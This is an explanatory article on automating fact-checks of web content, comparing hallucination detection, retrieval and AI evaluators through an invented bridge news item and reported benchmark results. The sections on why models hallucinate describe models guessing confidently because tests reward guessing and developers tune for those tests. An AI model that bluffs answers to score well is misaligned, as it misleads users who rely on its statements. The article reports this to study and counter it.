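# Automating trustworthiness checks on web content with hallucination detection, retrieval and AI evaluators

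## What is being checked, and what are the three methods?

Fact-checking means assessing whether claims in speech or writing are true. Publishers check claims before they print them, and organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check statements already in circulation. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that checking a single claim takes several hours or even days, because a journalist has to search many sources, judge how reliable each one is and compare them. Manual fact-checking cannot keep up with the amount of text that appears online.

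Automated fact-checking gives some or all of this work to software. Current tools run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and these models can be inaccurate themselves. Researchers have developed three methods for keeping them accurate: detecting made-up claims in a model's output, retrieving documents for the model to use before it answers, and using one model to grade another's output. Each method could also be applied to a web page or post that somebody else wrote, but whether that works depends partly on what one wants to know about the page.

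### What "trustworthy" can mean

Take an invented news item:

> The Alder Bridge, opened in 1932, was closed on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks. Accidents on it have doubled since the council cut its repair budget.

A reader who wonders whether to trust this may want to know if its statements are true, or if the site that published it is usually reliable. Or the reader may worry about the overall impression, because most people will come away thinking that the budget cut caused the accidents, although the text never says so.

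Researchers who study misinformation have defined it in all of these ways. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, describes some studies that define misinformation by the credibility of the source and others that define it by whether fact-checkers or expert consensus contradict the content. The statement treats these definitions as complementary but bases its own on manipulation, because the most problematic information is often not completely false.

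Rating sources is attractive because one rating covers every page on a site. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) rates whole sites as low, medium or high in credibility from the articles they publish, and gives recent years more weight because a site can improve or decline. But such a rating is a kind of average, so it can mislead about a single page, as when a good local paper misprints the year the bridge opened or a bad site reports the closure correctly.

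Misleading impressions are harder to define. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) calls content misleading when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Its example is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence misleads even though both halves are true. The word "since" creates the same kind of impression in the Alder Bridge item.

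In early 2021 the most shared story on Facebook was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The report was accurate, but at the time there was no evidence that the vaccine had caused the death. A checker that tests only whether each statement is true would have passed it. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes a study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined survey results with AI to estimate how more than 13,000 Facebook posts affected people's willingness to get vaccinated. Unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of the posts that fact-checkers had flagged. The flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. The exact multiple deserves some caution because it comes from modelled effects on intentions.

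### From a paragraph to a verdict

Most work on automated checking concerns the truth of single claims and follows a design that Vlachos and Riedel based on journalists' methods in *Fact Checking* (2014). The design has four stages: extract the statements to check, turn them into questions, get answers from relevant sources, and reach a verdict. Later researchers mostly describe three steps (find the claims, gather evidence, give a verdict), and this framework still guides the field, according to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). Systems implement the steps differently. ClaimBuster, a 2017 system described in *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), had a separate component that matched new claims to ones that fact-checkers had already dealt with. RealTiCheck, built for claims less than a day old, has language models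 search the web for news reports and weigh what they find (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, 2026).

**Finding the claims** means deciding what is worth checking and what anyone could check at all. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as a statement that is factual but uncheckable, since nobody can collect evidence for it. Everything in the Alder Bridge item is checkable in principle, and it splits into five claims:

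1. The Alder Bridge opened in 1932.
2. The Alder Bridge closed on Tuesday.
3. Inspectors found cracks in the Alder Bridge before it closed.
4. The council cut the repair budget for the Alder Bridge.
5. Accidents on the Alder Bridge have doubled since the council cut that budget.

Even this short list involves some interpretation. "Accidents on it" makes no sense on its own, so the splitter has to add the bridge's name. "Its repair budget" could mean the bridge's budget or the council's budget for all repairs, and claim 4 uses only one of these readings. Language models do the mechanical part of the splitting well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from AI-written answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 more (3.2 percent) made no sense without the surrounding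 text.

More importantly, no claim on the list says the cut caused the accidents. A checker could return "supported" five times without checking that causal link, which is what most readers will remember. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model write out what readers are likely to infer and checking those inferences too, but they do not test this. Vlachos and Riedel excluded such cases. Of 221 statements that journalists had checked, they kept 106, dropping predictions, statements that did not concern facts, statements whose verdicts relied on data not available online, and claims about causes. Their example of a causal claim was whether to credit a statistic to a particular law, much like the Alder Bridge case.

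**Gathering evidence** differs for each claim. A local history might settle the opening date, and a council notice the closure. Claim 5 needs accident counts from before and after the cut, and the answer may depend on which months one compares. Vlachos and Riedel cite a British example in which George Osborne, then chancellor, said that real household disposable income was rising. Income was up or down depending on the quarters chosen, and Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the statement half true.

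**The verdict** is usually one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the system often doesn't assess the evidence itself. Most checkers are built on the assumption that their source, such as Wikipedia or the top results of a search engine, is trustworthy. If the local history wrongly gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened, a checker can correctly label "opened in 1932" as supported even though the claim is false.

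### The three methods

A language model first learns from its training text which words, and so which statements, are likely in which contexts. A second stage of training turns it into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions and follows instructions. Training also encodes many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A fact that appears in thousands of documents is encoded strongly, but one that appears only once may hardly be encoded at all.

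A **hallucination** is a statement by a language model that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such errors to two causes. Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so a model can only reproduce the ones its training text covered well enough. Most tests of language models also reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the word first described translations that had nothing to do with the source text, and that many researchers now use it for anything factually wrong. Tests of summaries still use the older sense. *GauntletScore*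 (2026) reports October 2026 figures from one such test, a leaderboard kept by the company Vectara, on which the latest models of four leading American developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. *Hallucination detection* means trying to estimate, from a model's outputs or internal signals, whether a given statement is a hallucination. One such signal is disagreement between repeated answers, as with the three birthdays.

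**Retrieval-augmented generation**, or retrieval for short, has a model search for documents first and answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their system converts a question into numbers in the same way, finds the passages that match best, and gives them to a language model along with the question. They wanted to improve the model's own answers and let people inspect and update the knowledge behind them. They also tested the system on FEVER, a collection of claims to label as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia. It labelled 72.5 percent correctly, compared with 64.0 percent for the language model alone.

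An **AI evaluator** is a language model that grades a text or another model's output, a practice also called "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, because paying people to compare chatbots was slow and expensive. An evaluator can choose the better of two answers, score a single answer, or score an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the standard instructions, but in only 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several models that developers have since trained specifically for judging.

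### When a person wrote the text

All three methods were developed around the output of language models. The Alder Bridge item is someone else's writing, which changes the task for each method.

Hallucination detection changes the most when it is applied to web content. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in its own output from the truth of an arbitrary claim, whoever wrote it. Asking the model again and comparing its answers no longer works, because no prompt produced the reporter's sentence. The detector can use only what happens inside a model as it processes the words "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932", which means the probability it assigns to them and the pattern of internal activity they set off. Those signals might help check claim 1 if the training text covered the bridge,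 but they can help very little with claim 2, since a model that finished training before Tuesday has no record of what happened that day.

Retrieval suits claims about this week's news, and claims about the budget and the accident figures if the council publishes them. But the model has to compare a claim someone else wrote with the retrieved documents, instead of using them to write an answer. Someone also has to decide what the checker should return when the search finds nothing, since the claim may be false or the council may just not have updated its website.

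An AI evaluator could compare claim 5 with the accident figures and give a verdict, or grade another model's verdict. It is also the most likely of the three methods to help with the implied cause, because it can read the whole paragraph. Its agreement with people about which chatbot answers they prefer is weak evidence that it would do any of these jobs well. Hallucination detection could then check the explanation that accompanies the verdict, which is its original use because the explanation is AI output. Combinations of this kind are already in use on the social network X, where AI programs draft notes on other people's posts.

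### How researchers score a checker

Suppose a checker reads 100 claims, 20 of them false, and flags those it rates as false.

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| False claims (20) | 16 | 4 (misses) |
| True claims (80) | 8 (false alarms) | 72 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower one.

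*Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, with every verdict weighted equally. The same calculation for the true claims gives an F1 of 0.92, so the macro-F1 is about 0.83. Macro-F1 helps identify checkers that do well only on the common verdict. Software that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of these 100 claims, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44. One version of the site-rating system by Eldifrawi and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro-F1 of only 0.71 when it sorted sites into five levels of factual reliability.

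It also helps to look at accuracy for each verdict separately, because the overall figure can hide large differences. Bernardelle and colleagues gave an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, claims from the FEVEROUS dataset with no evidence attached. The model was right 62 percent of the time overall, but it correctly labelled 91 percent of the refuted claims and only 34 percent of the supported ones.

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and the designer chooses the balance. RealTiCheck, built by Arya and colleagues, labels a claim as supported when the share of evidence backing it reaches an adjustable threshold. With the threshold at 75 percent, its "supported" verdicts had a precision of 0.88. A threshold of 25 percent balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83.

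Many detection methods produce a suspicion score instead of a verdict. Researchers often evaluate these methods by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a reader would see, because that depends on the cut-off for flagging a claim and, heavily, on how rare false claims are in the text.

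## How can software tell that a language model is making something up?

### Why models guess, and how often

Kalai and colleagues, who traced the wrong birthdays to the lack of a learnable pattern, also estimated how many such errors to expect. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly must also write some false statements, and the share of false statements it writes is at least about twice the share it sorts wrongly. This holds when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays (364 wrong dates for each right one), and when the model's probabilities roughly match its training text.

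For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the result gives a minimum hallucination rate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays after the first stage of training. A model could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing, and developers tune their models to do well on those tests.

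A test can remove this incentive to guess by taking off a point for each wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, *AA-Omniscience*, for the company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

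Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis has since dropped the questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent.

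A model that answered 79 of 100 questions correctly would give only 10 or 11 wrong answers even with a hallucination rate of 50 percent, but those would look just like the right ones. A low rate can come from caution as well as from knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the revised test, at 8 percent. If a model with that rate answered 10 of 100 questions correctly, it would give about 7 wrong answers and no full answer to the other 83.

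### Comparing repeated answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors into three classes by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only the text that a model produces, so they work with any chatbot. Gray-box methods also use the probabilities the model assigned to that text, and white-box methods use the model's internal activity.

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation than any other black-box method. It helps only if answers given with 90 percent confidence are right more often than those given with 50 percent. Li and colleagues found only a weak link between stated confidence and correctness in the open models they tested. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58 across all their tasks, not much better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

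Asking the same question several times usually works better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones at random, so the answers can differ. They tend to agree if the training text covered the fact well, and to vary if the model is guessing, as the three birthdays did. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, uses this *self-consistency* to check an answer. It collects further answers to the same question and measures how far each supports or contradicts the original.

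Suppose a chatbot writes that the Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and a Scottish engineer designed it. If it answers the same question five more times, always giving 1932 but naming engineers from five different countries, the date looks more reliable than the engineer's nationality. On Llama-3.2-3B, two versions of SelfCheckGPT, which checks for this kind of agreement, had average AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.68. Measuring how many words the answers had in common did about as well, at 0.69.

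### Perplexity and semantic entropy

A model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Developers who can see the probability of each token can calculate an answer's *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely its tokens were according to the model. High perplexity suggests that the answer is a guess. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and 10 if the mean was one tenth.

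Perplexity also rises when a model has many ways of saying the same thing. Asked when a bridge opened, a model might assign almost all its probability to answers that give 1932, but split it among "It opened in 1932", "The bridge dates from 1932" and dozens of other wordings. Each wording then has a low probability, even though the model has little uncertainty about the date.

Semantic entropy deals with this by ignoring the wording. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal applied it to hallucinations. It takes three steps:

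1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Find the share *p* of the answers that falls in each group, and compute H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, adding up over the groups.

Say that ten answers to "When did the Alder Bridge open?" fall into a group of seven that mean 1932, a group of two that mean 1923 and a single answer that means 1935. Then

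H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have the highest possible entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers that all give the same year, such as 1932, have an entropy of 0, even if that year is wrong.

Counting answers in this way requires only text. The fuller version also weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which is why semantic entropy counts as a gray-box method. Both versions take a lot of computation because they require generating extra answers and comparing them. In 2024 Kossen and others proposed the semantic entropy probe, which takes less computation because it estimates H from a model's internal activity while it writes a single answer. Researchers now mostly use semantic entropy as a baseline for newer methods, many of which are also probes.

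### Training a probe to spot invented details

As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the list has 8,192 numbers. Their pattern often differs between true and invented details. Nobody can read the numbers directly, but a small classifier called a probe can learn the difference from examples.

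To train one, researchers collect text, label which parts are hallucinations, run the text through the model and save the hidden states from one layer. They then search for the weights that best separate the two kinds of example. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the result is

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Here **h** is the hidden state and **w** holds one weight for each number in it. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to squeeze the total into a range from 0 to 1. The result estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

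Labelling hallucinations is the expensive part. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. They started with about 25,000 prompts on scientific topics, famous people, court cases and other subjects that call for many specific details. Several open models answered a sample of these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and similar items in each answer and searched the web for evidence. Items it could not support counted as hallucinations.

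A single token may contain the error in a labelled phrase. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the error may be detectable only at the last digits. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained the probe so that one high-scoring token is enough to flag a phrase, while every token in a correct phrase has to score low. They also built a stronger version that adds a small number of trainable parameters (LoRA adapters) to the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, but penalizing such changes kept them very small in Llama-3.1-8B, with little loss in detection performance.

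The tests used new prompts. For long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC | Share of invented items caught, with 10 percent of genuine items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39 percent |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65 percent |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72 percent |

Semantic entropy did better on short trivia questions than on long answers, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the probes reached 0.95 and 0.98 on the same questions. The comparison on long answers is not entirely fair, because Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy for questions with a single short answer and Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it.

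Even the best probe makes many mistakes. If an answer contained 100 names and dates and 10 of them were invented, the probe would catch about 7 of those and wrongly flag about 9 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer whenever the probe's score got too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but any meaningful drop in hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for practical use.

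The labels are sometimes wrong. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84 percent of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81 percent of them but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. Because the same system labelled the test answers, the probe may sometimes have been marked wrong when it was right, or marked right when it made the same error as Claude.

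The probe also was not designed to catch sentences in which the names are real but the relationship between them is false. For example, a chatbot might credit the Alder Bridge to a real engineer who built a different bridge. Obeso and colleagues' system can sometimes label a whole phrase in such cases.

### How much does access to the model help?

Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that internal signals are clearly better than the alternatives. The results of OpenHalDet, a comparison by Li and colleagues, are more mixed. It covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, from trivia questions to computer code. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote the answers, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, compared them with reference answers to label hallucinations. Every detector scored the same answers, and methods that compare repeated answers were given five extra answers per question.

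The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is SAPLMA, a simple design that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023.

| Task | Stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Probe (SAPLMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
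| Summarising | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Science problems | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Writing code | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Using software tools | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Questions in many languages | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

On this model, a white-box method was the best of all 16 detectors in seven of the eight kinds of task. A version of SelfCheckGPT did best in the eighth, questions in many languages. Access to the model's internals therefore raises the ceiling, as Li and colleagues put it, but doesn't guarantee a robust gain. On Llama-3.2-3B, text-based, probability-based and white-box detectors each had an average AUROC of 0.66. The white-box methods ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 there, so a poorly chosen probe can easily do worse than comparing a few answers.

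The ranking also changes with the model. For summaries, SAPLMA scored 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.64. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA fell to 0.57 while SelfCheckGPT rose to 0.70. Summaries were hard for every method on Llama-3.1-8B, and none scored above 0.68.

Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, close to chance for mathematics and for answers from retrieved documents. Long answers may be part of the reason. Two worked solutions to a mathematics problem rarely mean exactly the same thing, even if they reach the same result, so most of the five answers could end up in separate groups.

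Perplexity is a good choice when the probabilities are available, because it needs only one answer and matched or beat SelfCheckGPT in most rows of the table. Probes also need little computation once trained. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, found that a simple probe performed about as well as methods that need many answers, with up to 100 times less computation.

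### Do simple probes match complex ones?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many probes that track how hidden states change from layer to layer or combine signals in complicated ways. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested whether the added complexity helps. They used three open models and three datasets in which each example has a factual and a hallucinated version. A linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of the 12 more complex designs they built improved on it.

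They also found that a linear probe works well because most of the signal is a simple shift between the average hidden state of the factual examples and that of the hallucinated ones. The difference between the two averages is a single direction in the space of hidden states. Measuring only how far each example lies along that direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing the direction reduced the probe's AUROC to 0.499, which is chance.

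However, the models in these experiments only read text supplied by the datasets, whereas hallucination detection has to work on text that a model writes itself. In a small follow-up, Lee and colleagues applied the same direction to a Qwen model's own answers, and the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, which is no better than chance.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that ready-made examples have inflated results across the field. A method that used only the wording of the answers to separate correct from hallucinated ones scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular test set. DRIFT, their complex probe, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 on answers that the model wrote freely to the same questions. A high score on such a test may mostly reflect how differently people or programs phrase invented answers.

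Simple probes still held up on HaluBench, a test with freely written answers. On answers by Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA scored 0.911 and DRIFT 0.915, a difference too small to matter. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, both did no better than chance. Li and colleagues got 0.78 for SAPLMA on the same dataset, using a different model and different labels. It is hard to know which figure to trust, partly because Hussain and Kantarcioglu say every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their own results include a 0.39 and a 0.78.

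There is good evidence that a linear probe can detect most of what a more complicated probe would detect from the same hidden states. Obeso and colleagues also changed the model itself with LoRA adapters, which raised the score by another 0.03 on long answers. The training examples seem to matter more than the probe's design.

### Consistent errors, new subjects and closed models

Any method that looks for disagreement will miss an error the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, the model that invented the three birthdays, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" in all ten attempts, but the word has only one. An even split between those two answers would give a semantic entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 in the Alder Bridge example, where most of the answers agreed on 1932.

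Common misconceptions may be even harder to detect, because the training text repeats them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. One measured how much a model's hidden states varied over ten answers to the same question. Its AUROC was 0.27, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to rate false answers as safer than true ones. They attribute this to myths that the model produces with confidence. Token probabilities were hardly more useful, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

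Probes have a better chance of catching these errors because they learn from labelled mistakes and don't depend on disagreement. SAPLMA reached 0.75 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. But the score based only on wording reached 0.69 on the same questions, so the probe's real advantage could be small.

Probes can also fail on material unlike their training examples. Lee and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false in one dataset was almost unrelated to the direction in another. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 there but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. The LoRA probe from Obeso and colleagues generalized better, scoring 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics, neither of which was in its training data. The most likely explanation is its broad training set, which mixed long answers on many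 subjects with short ones. Their probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than those trained on long answers.

The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't give outsiders access to hidden states. Outsiders can instead compare repeated answers, or pass a closed model's text through an open model, called the *observer*, and read its hidden states. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes from five open models on one another's answers, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on a model's own answers. Han and colleagues also used smaller open models to check text from other models.

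*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a second language model, the observer, to detect statements that lack support in the documents the writing model was working from. Each probe works with only one observer and one layer, so switching to a newer observer means extracting the hidden states again, which takes less than an hour per model on a single graphics processor. The study does not compare its results with probes on the writing model's own hidden states, which are unavailable for closed models, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using an observer instead.

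A small observer's training may also not cover the facts needed to check a larger model's text. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, possibly because the larger models' text contained correct facts that were missing from the observer's training. The same could happen with a news article, which an observer can process in the same way.

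## Does hallucination detection work on text that people wrote?

A model's uncertainty is a useful warning sign in its own answers, because a model that lacks a fact will often guess. But a reporter who wrote that the Alder Bridge opened in 1932 may have copied the date from a plaque. If the model's training text never mentioned the bridge, the model's uncertainty is no evidence against the date. A model can also be certain and wrong. For example, if the bridge closed after the model was trained, the model might still answer every time that it is open.

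### Why the usual signals don't carry over

No prompt produced the news article, so a checker that compares repeated answers would have to invent a question, such as "When did the Alder Bridge open?", and ask it ten times. Semantic entropy only measures how much the answers differ from one another, so the ten answers in the earlier example, most of which gave 1932, have an entropy of 0.80 whether the article gives 1932 or 1950. The checker would instead have to count how many answers agree with the article, and that count would depend on the question it invented. For example, the claim that accidents have doubled since the budget cut could become a question about the accidents, the budget or the dates.

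Perplexity needs no prompt, but it mixes truth with wording. "Folk first traipsed over the Alder Bridge in 1932" makes much the same claim as the reporter's sentence in far less probable words, and a popular myth may be more probable than either. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to remove the effect of wording by computing the probability of a claim twice, once after a phrase that introduces a true statement and once after a phrase that introduces a false one:

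E = log P(claim | "true") − log P(claim | "false").

Odd wording should lower both probabilities by a similar amount, so most of its effect cancels out. On simple English statements, this score had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for perplexity. The averages over eight languages were lower, at 0.69 for this score and 0.64 for perplexity. Another score, which compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" when the model is asked whether the claim is true, also averaged 0.69.

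Hidden states depend on wording too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, scrambled their word order or translated them. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes separated true from false almost perfectly for the original simple statements (AUROC of at least 0.96). The scores fell as the wording became less like the model's training text, even though the researchers trained new probes on the altered statements. Misspelled or slangy social media posts could well cause the same problem.

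### Fact-checking without retrieval

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how well detectors judge claims from any source. In the task they call *fact-checking without retrieval*, a method is given only the text of one claim, with no search or surrounding article, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. They compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-4-mini. They left out methods that compare repeated answers.

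Their own method, INTRA, is a probe that combines several layers of the model. It presents the claim to the model as if it were the model's own reply to the instruction "Generate true statement", and then takes three steps:

1. In each layer *l*, compute a weighted average of the hidden states of the claim's tokens, **h**ₗ = Σ αₗᵢ **h**ₗᵢ. Training sets the weights αₗᵢ, so an informative token, perhaps the year, can count for more than "the".
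2. Turn each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true with a linear classifier, *p*ₗ = σ(**W** · **h**ₗ).
3. Adjust the probabilities so that every layer's scores have the same distribution, written *q*(*p*ₗ), and add them up with a second set of learned weights: INTRA = Σ βₗ *q*(*p*ₗ) + *b*.

INTRA uses only the middle layers, 11 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B, because the first and last layers predict truth less well. Combining the middle layers gave an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for layer 16 alone.

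The training claims came from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and a larger model rewrote each answer as a claim. The other eight datasets therefore tested whether INTRA works on unfamiliar kinds of material. People wrote the claims in only two of them. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims checked by human annotators, and X-Fact contains short statements in 25 languages, labeled by expert fact-checkers. Vazhentsev and colleagues removed claims that made no sense on their own, including about half of X-Fact, which left 349 claims from AVeriTeC and 1,131 from X-Fact.

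The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last two columns, the model itself labelled each claim true or false, first from memory and then with five Google search snippets.

| Dataset | Who wrote the claims | Perplexity | Simple probe (SAPLMA) | INTRA | Asking the model | Asking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | People | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| X-Fact | People | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
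| PopQA | Language model | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| WildHallucinations | Language model | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| UHead | Language model | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cities | Template | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With Llama, INTRA and asking the model with search both averaged 0.78 across all nine datasets. That average is misleading for web content, because INTRA was clearly worse on both sets of human-written claims and made up for it on PopQA, where it had trained on similar claims. Without PopQA, search averaged 0.78 and INTRA 0.76. With the other two models, INTRA scored only 0.56 on AVeriTeC and 0.58 to 0.59 on X-Fact, not much better than chance, while search scored between 0.72 and 0.77.

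INTRA did surprisingly well on obscure facts. Vazhentsev and colleagues split PopQA into five groups by the popularity of each subject's Wikipedia page, and INTRA beat the other methods in every group. It also scored 0.74 on WildHallucinations, which covers subjects missing from Wikipedia. But these claims all came from Llama's own answers. Llama probably guessed when it lacked a fact, so a probe could do well just by detecting that a claim was unfamiliar to the model. A local reporter's sentence may be true but unfamiliar because few people have written about its subject. This could help explain the weak results on human-written claims, though Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test it.

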